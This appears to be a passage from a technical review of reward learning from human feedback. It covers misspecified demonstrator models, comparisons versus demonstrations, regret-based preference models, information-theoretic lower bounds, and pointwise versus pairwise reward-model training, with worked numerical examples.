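Skalse and Abate ask which wrong assumptions about a demonstrator still lead to a usable reward function. In their analysis, the learner sees unlimited demonstrations and picks any reward function that would produce exactly that behaviour under its model of the demonstrator. An error in the model is tolerable if every reward function the learner could pick is equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies the same way.

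A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations tolerates no errors by either standard. One that assumes Boltzmann-rational demonstrations does much better by the weaker standard, because it finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose H1 is true, but awkward controls make someone pick A 60% of the time, C 25% and B 15%. The learner correctly infers that A is best. But it also infers that C is better than B, which would matter if A became unavailable.

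By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong β but to no other error. If the learner assumes β is 50 when it is actually 5, it infers reward differences a tenth of their real size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even when outcomes are uncertain.

This differs from the table above, where a wrong β led to the wrong hypothesis, because Skalse and Abate let the learner shrink or stretch the whole reward function to make up for its error. The learner in the running example can't do this because every hypothesis fixes the best option at 1 and the worst at 0. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the candidate reward functions also had a fixed overall size, and the learner had only five answers.

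Skalse and Abate prove that with any of the standard models of human behavior, even a small error about how strongly the person discounts later rewards, or about how actions affect the environment, can lead to a very inaccurate reward function.

Suppose a person values coffee at 1 and lunch at 2, and lunch loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Lunch in ten steps is then worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to them. If they are Boltzmann-rational, their choices between coffee now and lunch in ten steps would reveal this value. But if the learner assumes that lunch loses only 5% per step, it infers that immediate lunch is worth 0.70/0.95¹⁰ = 1.16. When lunch is six steps away, the learner estimates its value at 0.86 and provides coffee, although the person values that lunch at 1.06 and would prefer to wait.

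The simulations with myopic people were more encouraging than the theorems because they measured average results on grids with only four unknown rewards. The theorems require the learner to succeed on every possible reward function. They therefore show that success can't be guaranteed, but not that errors about discounting usually cause serious harm.

### Why unreliable people may reveal more through comparisons

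β also affects which channel a learner should use. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the expected information gain from the best available question of each type, assuming the same β for every type. Demonstrations revealed the most when people were reliable, and comparisons revealed more when they were not.

They explain this with a toy environment in which most options say little about the reward function. Suppose a restaurant knows that a customer cares about either salt or sugar, and that they either like it or dislike it. These are four equally likely hypotheses, or 2 bits of uncertainty. For each of salt and sugar, the menu has four kinds of dish:

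- one with a very high level
- one with none
- nine with slightly more than usual
- nine with slightly less than usual

A customer who cares about that ingredient values each of the two extreme dishes at 1 or −1, depending on their taste, and each mild one at 0.2 or −0.2. They value every dish in the other group at 0.1.

In a demonstration, the customer can order any of the 40 dishes. In a comparison, the restaurant offers the very salty dish and the one without salt. The table gives the expected information gain from each.

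| β | Demonstration (bits) | Comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.50 |

At a β of 1, the customer orders almost at random, and 36 of the 40 dishes are mild ones that reveal little about their taste. The comparison leaves those dishes out. At a β of 5, the customer usually finds the dish they like best, which reveals both what they care about and whether they like it. The comparison reveals at most half a bit on average, because half the time the customer cares about sugar and picks between the two salt dishes at random.

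Whether a comparison or a demonstration is better therefore depends on the environment as well as on β. Comparisons would do better if there were more mild dishes. Adding ingredients would favour demonstrations, because the restaurant would be less likely to ask about the ingredient that matters. If salt were the only ingredient that could matter, the comparison would be better at every β.

### Should a learner still begin with demonstrations?

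Ghosal and colleagues criticise the common advice to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues doesn't rebut this criticism, because it concerns only the order of the questions, not whether an unreliable person's demonstration is worth collecting.

A wrong β can mislead a learner that chooses its own questions both when it picks a question and when it interprets the answer, and a further set of simulations separates these two effects. In the first simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the correct β values to choose questions mattered most, because they led the learner to ask for comparisons. Interpreting those comparisons with a β of 1 did less harm, because it only underestimated the true value of 10.

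In the second case, the learner assumed a β of 10 for every channel, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. It still mostly chose demonstrations, the most reliable channel, but gave too much weight to the mistakes in them. The β used to interpret the answers therefore mattered more here than the β used to choose the channel.

Starting with demonstrations makes sense when the learner has evidence that the person can give good ones. Otherwise, it is safer to start with a short calibration in each channel. If that isn't possible, the learner should assume a low β for demonstrations and choose its first question accordingly.

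### What people judge when they compare

A learner can also be wrong about what people's answers refer to. Most methods assume that someone who compares two short clips of behaviour adds up the rewards in each and tends to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

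V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the person could still collect from that point. The model then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to regret instead of summed reward, with lower regret being better.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts five steps from its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, because −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

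When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision and ignores luck. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers a clip of the gamble to one of the safe action, even if the gamble in the clip lost.

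If the learner assumes that this person adds up rewards, it infers that losing 10 is better than getting nothing, and that winning and losing are equally good. It still recommends the gamble, which is right at these odds. But it would also recommend the gamble if the chance of winning fell to one in ten, when the gamble is worth −7.9 on average.

More generally, a learner that makes this error infers how much worse each action is than the best one available, and mistakes that shortfall for the reward. Unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β would reveal the same shortfalls. If people judge regret, comparisons therefore lose some of their advantage over demonstrations, because they no longer show how good each outcome is independently of how the person could have reached it.

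Knox and colleagues nevertheless argue that regret would be the better model for people to follow. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies, even if people never err. The clips with zero regret rank highest and consist entirely of optimal actions.

Error-free comparisons based on summed reward offer no such guarantee, because ranking outcomes doesn't reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. Adding 2 to the reward for every step also leaves comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. In the robot example, this would turn a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, so the best policy would be to never reach the goal.

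### Evidence that people judge regret

Knox and colleagues tested both models with workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers learned a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who seemed inattentive or hadn't understood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

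Each model's score was the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, the summed reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The summed reward model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 54% and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

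In a second analysis, of pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how much each clip improved or worsened the van's position. This is evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, though it doesn't show that they calculate regret. Because the game had no random outcomes, the study also couldn't show whether people would prefer a wise gamble that lost.

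When the learner had between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With larger samples, both models did well, and the regret model was usually slightly better. The summed-reward model did worse than random driving without the clips that the researchers had collected specifically to help it.

### Changing how people answer

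Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model a learner already uses, rather than improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The table shows whether people's answers were significantly closer to each model than a control group's answers were.

| Intervention | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
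|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's sum or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, comparing clips from another | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Yes, slightly | No |

The first method had about 40 people in each group, and the others had 9 or 10. Displaying the figures shows that people's answers can change, but it has no direct practical use because it requires a known reward function. Training can work without one if what people learn carries over to a new task. Training on regret did not carry over, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the calculation and then a second game tired people out. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

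Changing the question is the method that takes the least effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to make people consider both a clip's rewards and where it left the van moved their answers significantly towards regret instead. Wording can therefore affect what people judge, but not always as researchers intend.

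Getting people to follow the assumed model didn't always improve what the learner inferred. In the original game, people trained to add up rewards did this much more consistently than the control group, yet the reward functions learned from their comparisons led to good driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that comparisons of summed reward leave out.

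One suggestion is to collect some answers under a model based on summed reward and some under a model based on regret. Comparisons of summed reward can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons of regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Collecting both would be most useful for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, because the two models largely coincide when people compare single chatbot responses.

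## Does the channel or the algorithm set the limit

A learner may reach wrong conclusions about what people want because it received too little information, which asking different questions would fix. It may also have received good information and used it badly, which a better learning algorithm would fix.

The argument that the channel sets the limit is that an algorithm has only the answers to work with. If two hypotheses give every possible answer the same probability, any algorithm will reach each conclusion equally often under both, so it can do no better than guess between them. This is true of H1 and H2 in the running example when a person demonstrates or compares A, B and C without error.

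This sets a minimum error rate for the learner that more data can't lower. Even with unlimited error-free demonstrations, the best algorithm picks the wrong hypothesis half the time, because in three cases out of four the person chooses A, which leaves three equally likely hypotheses. With unlimited error-free comparisons of A, B and C, it is wrong a quarter of the time.

The data-processing inequality extends the argument to channels that carry some information. No matter how an algorithm processes the answers, the KL divergence between its conclusions under two hypotheses can't exceed the divergence between the answers.

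### How many answers any algorithm needs

KL divergence also gives a minimum number of answers. If a learner has to decide between two equally likely hypotheses, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality puts its chance of error at no less than

¼ exp(−K),

where K is the KL divergence of all its answers together. With n independent answers to the same question, K is n times the divergence of one answer. An error rate of δ or less therefore requires

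n ≥ ln(1/4δ) / KL.

For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The bound holds for the divergence in either direction, and the smaller divergence gives the stronger bound. When a person with β = 5 compares A with B, one answer provides 0.51 nats on average if H1 is true and 0.24 if H2 is true. Dividing 1.61 by 0.24 gives 6.7, so no algorithm can tell H1 from H2 with a 5% error rate from fewer than seven answers.

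The next table gives this bound for several questions, along with the number of answers that the best algorithm needs. That algorithm picks whichever hypothesis makes the answers more probable. For example, with 15 comparisons of A and B at β = 5, it picks H1 if the person chose B at least twice.

| Question | Lower bound | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, error-free person | No number is enough | No number is enough |
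| A or B, β = 50 | 35,000 | 51,000 |
| A or B, β = 5 | 7 | 15 |
| B or a coin toss for A or C, β = 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B or a coin toss for A or C, β = 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Rating of B, σ = 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Rating of B, σ = 0.2 | 1 | 2 |

The bound is too low by a factor of up to about three, but it shows how much the choice of question matters. For a person with β = 50, replacing A with the coin toss cuts the number of answers needed from 51,000 to one, which no change of algorithm could do. A learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers faces the same kind of limit, because the divergences of successive answers still add up. The total divergence is at most n times that of the most informative question available.

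### Two lower bounds for alignment

Two papers from 2025 turn bounds of this kind into general claims about training AI systems on human feedback. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, supposes that two candidate reward functions disagree only in a fraction α of situations. In those situations, people's comparisons lean one way or the other by a margin ε, so an ε of 0.1 means a 60–40 split. Everywhere else the answers split 50–50 and carry no information. After n questions, the learner's expected loss under the less favourable of the two reward functions is at least

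(γ/4) exp(−nακ),

where γ is the reward at stake and κ = 4ε atanh(2ε) is the KL divergence of one informative answer.

If α is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, each question provides 0.004 nats on average. The minimum loss is about 5% of γ after 400 questions and less than 0.01% after 2,000. Because this bound shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows, it doesn't show that any gap has to last, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

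The definition of the bias causes a further problem. Gaikwad assumes that people choose the truly better action with probability ½ + ε under one reward function and ½ − ε under the other. Suppose there are two actions and the reward functions disagree about which is better, as in the paper's simulation. If ε is 0.1, people choose the first action 60% of the time under the first function, where it is the better one. Under the second function, the second action is better but people choose it only 40% of the time, so they still choose the first action 60% of the time. The distribution of choices is the same under both functions, so the KL divergence is zero.

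On that reading the limit is absolute, but the paper's remedy fails. Gaikwad argues that if something flagged the situations where the reward functions disagree, a learner could succeed by taking a majority vote over the answers there. But the majority would be the same under both functions. The formula for κ is correct only if people favour the better action 60% of the time in both cases, and that is ordinary noise, which enough answers will overcome. The paper is a working draft that describes simulations without giving results.

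Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a process with two stages, in which a person's values shape a judgement and the judgement shapes an answer. By the data-processing inequality, the answer can't carry more information about the values than either stage lets through. Call this maximum C. If there are M equally likely sets of values and each calls for a different action, Fano's inequality puts the chance of choosing a wrong action at no less than

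1 − (C + ln 2) / ln M.

With 1,024 possible sets of values and one bit per answer, the learner is wrong at least 80% of the time. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't bring the error rate below this limit.

The number of labels is missing because, in Cao's setup, each answer concerns a newly drawn target and the learner has to act on that target after a single answer. Earlier answers may teach it how people express themselves, but they reveal nothing about what the next person wants. This could describe a website that gets one click from each new visitor.

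If the same values lie behind all the answers, m answers can carry up to m times C, and the floor becomes 1 − (mC + ln 2)/ln M. In the example, it reaches zero at nine answers. This agrees with the delivery robot case, where ten well-chosen comparisons could pick out the best of 1,024 routes. The floor stays above zero for any number of labels only if there is a cap on the total information, not just on the information per answer. For error-free comparisons of A, B and C, the total is capped at an average of 1.5 bits.

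Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling, which is the learner's error on its training data plus

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here K measures how far the m labels moved the learner from its starting point, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The channel's capacity C limits K only to about mC, so K's contribution to the ceiling settles near √(C/2) instead of shrinking as m grows. When C is one bit, that contribution is 0.59 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, so the ceiling rules out very little.

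### Two learners with the same demonstrations

All these bounds describe the best possible algorithm, and the one a developer uses may do much worse. In Zhu and colleagues' study, for example, a learner that used the most probable weights kept losing reward on a problem that a pessimistic learner could solve with the same comparisons.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) find a similar contrast for demonstrations. They study questions with many correct answers, such as maths problems that call for a written solution. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and then has to answer new questions, where any correct answer is accepted. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model of the demonstrator that makes the observed answers most probable. Developers use it when they train language models on example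 answers.

Suppose every question can be answered yes or no, and the demonstrator always says no. The data perfectly fit both the hypothesis that only "no" is correct and the hypothesis that both answers are. A maximum-likelihood learner may therefore adopt the second and say yes to every new question, which would be wrong every time if only "no" is correct. A learner that always said no would be right under either hypothesis.

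That failure occurs only if the learner breaks a tie badly, but Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can also fail without a tie. Suppose the learner assumes that demonstrators choose evenly among all correct answers. One hypothesis counts ten answers to a question as correct and another counts eleven. Only one answer is on both lists, and the demonstrator always gives it. Each demonstration has a probability of 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/11 under the second, so maximum likelihood favours the shorter list, and more demonstrations make it favour that list more strongly. If the longer list is the right one, a learner that picks evenly from the shorter list is correct a tenth of the time, although it could be correct every time by giving the shared answer.

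Their own algorithm starts each hypothesis with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it and then sees the demonstrator's answer. It drops every hypothesis under which the demonstrator's answer is wrong. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those under which its own answer is wrong, although it gets no feedback on whether that answer was right.

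This learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of hypotheses. The hypotheses that support its answer always have at least as much total weight as those that support the demonstrator's, so doubling never adds more weight than dropping removes, and the total stays at or below N. The weight of the true hypothesis doubles with every mistake, and with 1,024 hypotheses it can double at most ten times without exceeding the total. A learner that drops hypotheses but never doubles any weights can make more than 500 mistakes.

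Both learners see the same demonstrations, so the difference between them comes from the algorithm and what the learner can assume. Maximum likelihood works well if the demonstrator's habits belong to a small known set. Joshi and colleagues argue that when demonstrators are optimal, assuming a small set of possible reward functions is weaker than assuming a small set of habits. The cases where maximum likelihood fails are constructed, so they don't show how often it fails in practice.

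The better algorithm answers about as well as the demonstrator but doesn't identify the reward function, so demonstrations are still limited when the options change.

### Separating the answers from the training method

Experiments with language models often change the kind of answer and the training method together, so it is hard to tell which one caused the result. In Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of rankings with willingness to pay, for example, the learner trained on willingness to pay had both extra information and a different loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

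In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and pairwise preferences for the same responses so that they could compare the two fairly. Annotators scored two responses to each prompt on five-point scales, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these judgments and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which a reward model has to pick the better response.

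| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, order only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength of preference as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength of preference as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with weights | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training makes full use of it, including the strength of each preference. The gap of 0.3 points between ratings and the best use of comparisons is too small to show that either is better. Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret, because the labels, the loss and the training examples all differed. The examples differed because the researchers left out comparisons on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference overall.

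The two middle rows differ only in the loss, because both methods used the same preferences and the same information about their strength. The margin method pushes the scores of two responses apart by at least the stated strength, while the weight method makes strong preferences count more. Their results differ by 1.2 points, four times the gap between ratings and comparisons. With this many test pairs, each result has a chance error of roughly half a point, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

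They also found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. No algorithm could work out those preferences from the two scores. However, the channels weren't fully separate, because the same people rated the responses just before comparing them.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) kept the comparisons the same and changed the loss. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because it is used to pick the best one, so any loss that leads to the right order will do, including that of an ordinary binary classifier. They ran more than 12,000 experiments with different language models, amounts of data and levels of noise, and report that classifier-based reward models were effective.

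Their argument holds when the system picks from a fixed set of responses, but not for gambles or for improvements that compete.

Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models are usually trained on few comparisons per response. Chatbot Arena used about 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In RLHF, each response typically appears in only one, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Scoring N unrelated items would take at least on the order of N ln N comparisons. Reward models can be trained with fewer because training relies on the assumption that similar responses have similar rewards. That assumption adds information that isn't in the comparisons, and the accuracy of the results depends on how well it holds.

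### Fitting ratings or the differences between them

The cleanest test of the loss so far, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trains two learners on exactly the same ratings. The pointwise learner fits each rating, while the pairwise learner fits the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. Both minimise squared error. Developers often turn ratings into pairs before training, and earlier studies disagreed about whether this helps.

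Lee and colleagues assume that the average rating of a response is a reward the learner can represent plus a disturbance that is the same for every response to a prompt. For example, raters might be generous about a topic they enjoy. The disturbance doesn't affect which response is best, and it cancels when the learner subtracts one rating from another for the same prompt.

Suppose each source that a response cites makes it better by 1 point. One prompt has responses with three and four sources, which raters score 3 and 4. Another prompt is on a topic they enjoy, and its responses, with no sources and one source, score 8 and 9. A pointwise learner that fits a straight line to these four ratings estimates that each source makes a response worse by 1.4 points, so it picks the worse response to both prompts. A pairwise learner uses only the differences within each prompt, so it correctly estimates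 that each source adds 1 point.

Now suppose there is no disturbance, so the second pair scores 0 and 1, but each rating has noise with variance σ². The pointwise learner can use the large difference between the two prompts, so its estimate of the value of a source has variance σ²/10. The pairwise learner can only average two small differences, so its estimate has variance σ², and it would need ten times as many ratings to be equally precise.

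The pairwise learner's success in the first case doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns only the best possible use of the ratings. The pointwise learner does badly because it treats the disturbance as reward. A learner that estimated how large disturbances tend to be could use the comparison between prompts when disturbances are small and ignore it when they are large.

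Lee and colleagues' guarantees follow the same pattern. When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the pointwise guarantee allows for an error of twice the average squared misfit of the best-fitting function on the list. More data don't reduce this term. (One equation in the paper divides it by the number of prompts, but the proof does not.) The pairwise guarantee has no such term. Both guarantees include an error that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, because more ratings for the same prompts give little information about new ones.

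When the reward is a weighted sum of features, neither guarantee is always better. The pairwise guarantee gets worse if responses to the same prompt rarely differ in a feature that matters. Both guarantees are upper limits on the error, so the learner with the worse guarantee may still do better on a particular problem.

Lee and colleagues then tested both learners on 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. The learners trained on 800 prompts and picked the best response to each of the other 200. With 64 or more ratings per prompt, the pairwise learner lost significantly less reward under all three reward models. With 512, its loss was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. With fewer than 64, the advantage was inconsistent. Data from people may never include 64 ratings per prompt, since annotators for HelpSteer2 rated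 only two responses to each.

A smaller experiment used scores for individual reasoning steps to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition maths problems. Training on pairs led to 16 correct answers instead of 15 with one type of model, and 13 instead of 10 with another. These differences are too small to mean much. The pairs also recorded only which step had the higher score, so the experiment changed the labels as well as the loss.

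The language-model experiments don't show why the pairwise learner did better, but a simulation varied the two effects separately. In each of 200 situations, the learners had ratings of eight actions. There were two kinds of action, and most of the eight in any one situation were of the same kind. The table shows how much more reward the pointwise learner lost than the pairwise learner, so a negative number means the pointwise learner did better.

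| Share of the rarer kind | No disturbance | Moderate disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

Except in the top row, the pairwise learner did only slightly worse than the other learner when there was no disturbance, and much better when there was a large one. Lee and colleagues also tried a learner that mixed the two losses and chose the mix that best predicted differences between ratings it hadn't trained on. It did about as well as the better of the first two learners whenever both kinds of action were present.

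In the top row, the learners never saw ratings of both kinds of action in the same situation, so the differences carried no information about which kind was better. The pointwise learner could still infer this by comparing situations, but the pairwise learner discarded that information by keeping only the differences. The mixed learner also did poorly because it judged each mix by the same differences. With no disturbance, the pairwise learner's disadvantage fell from 0.839 to 0.004 when just 2% of the rated actions were of the rarer kind.
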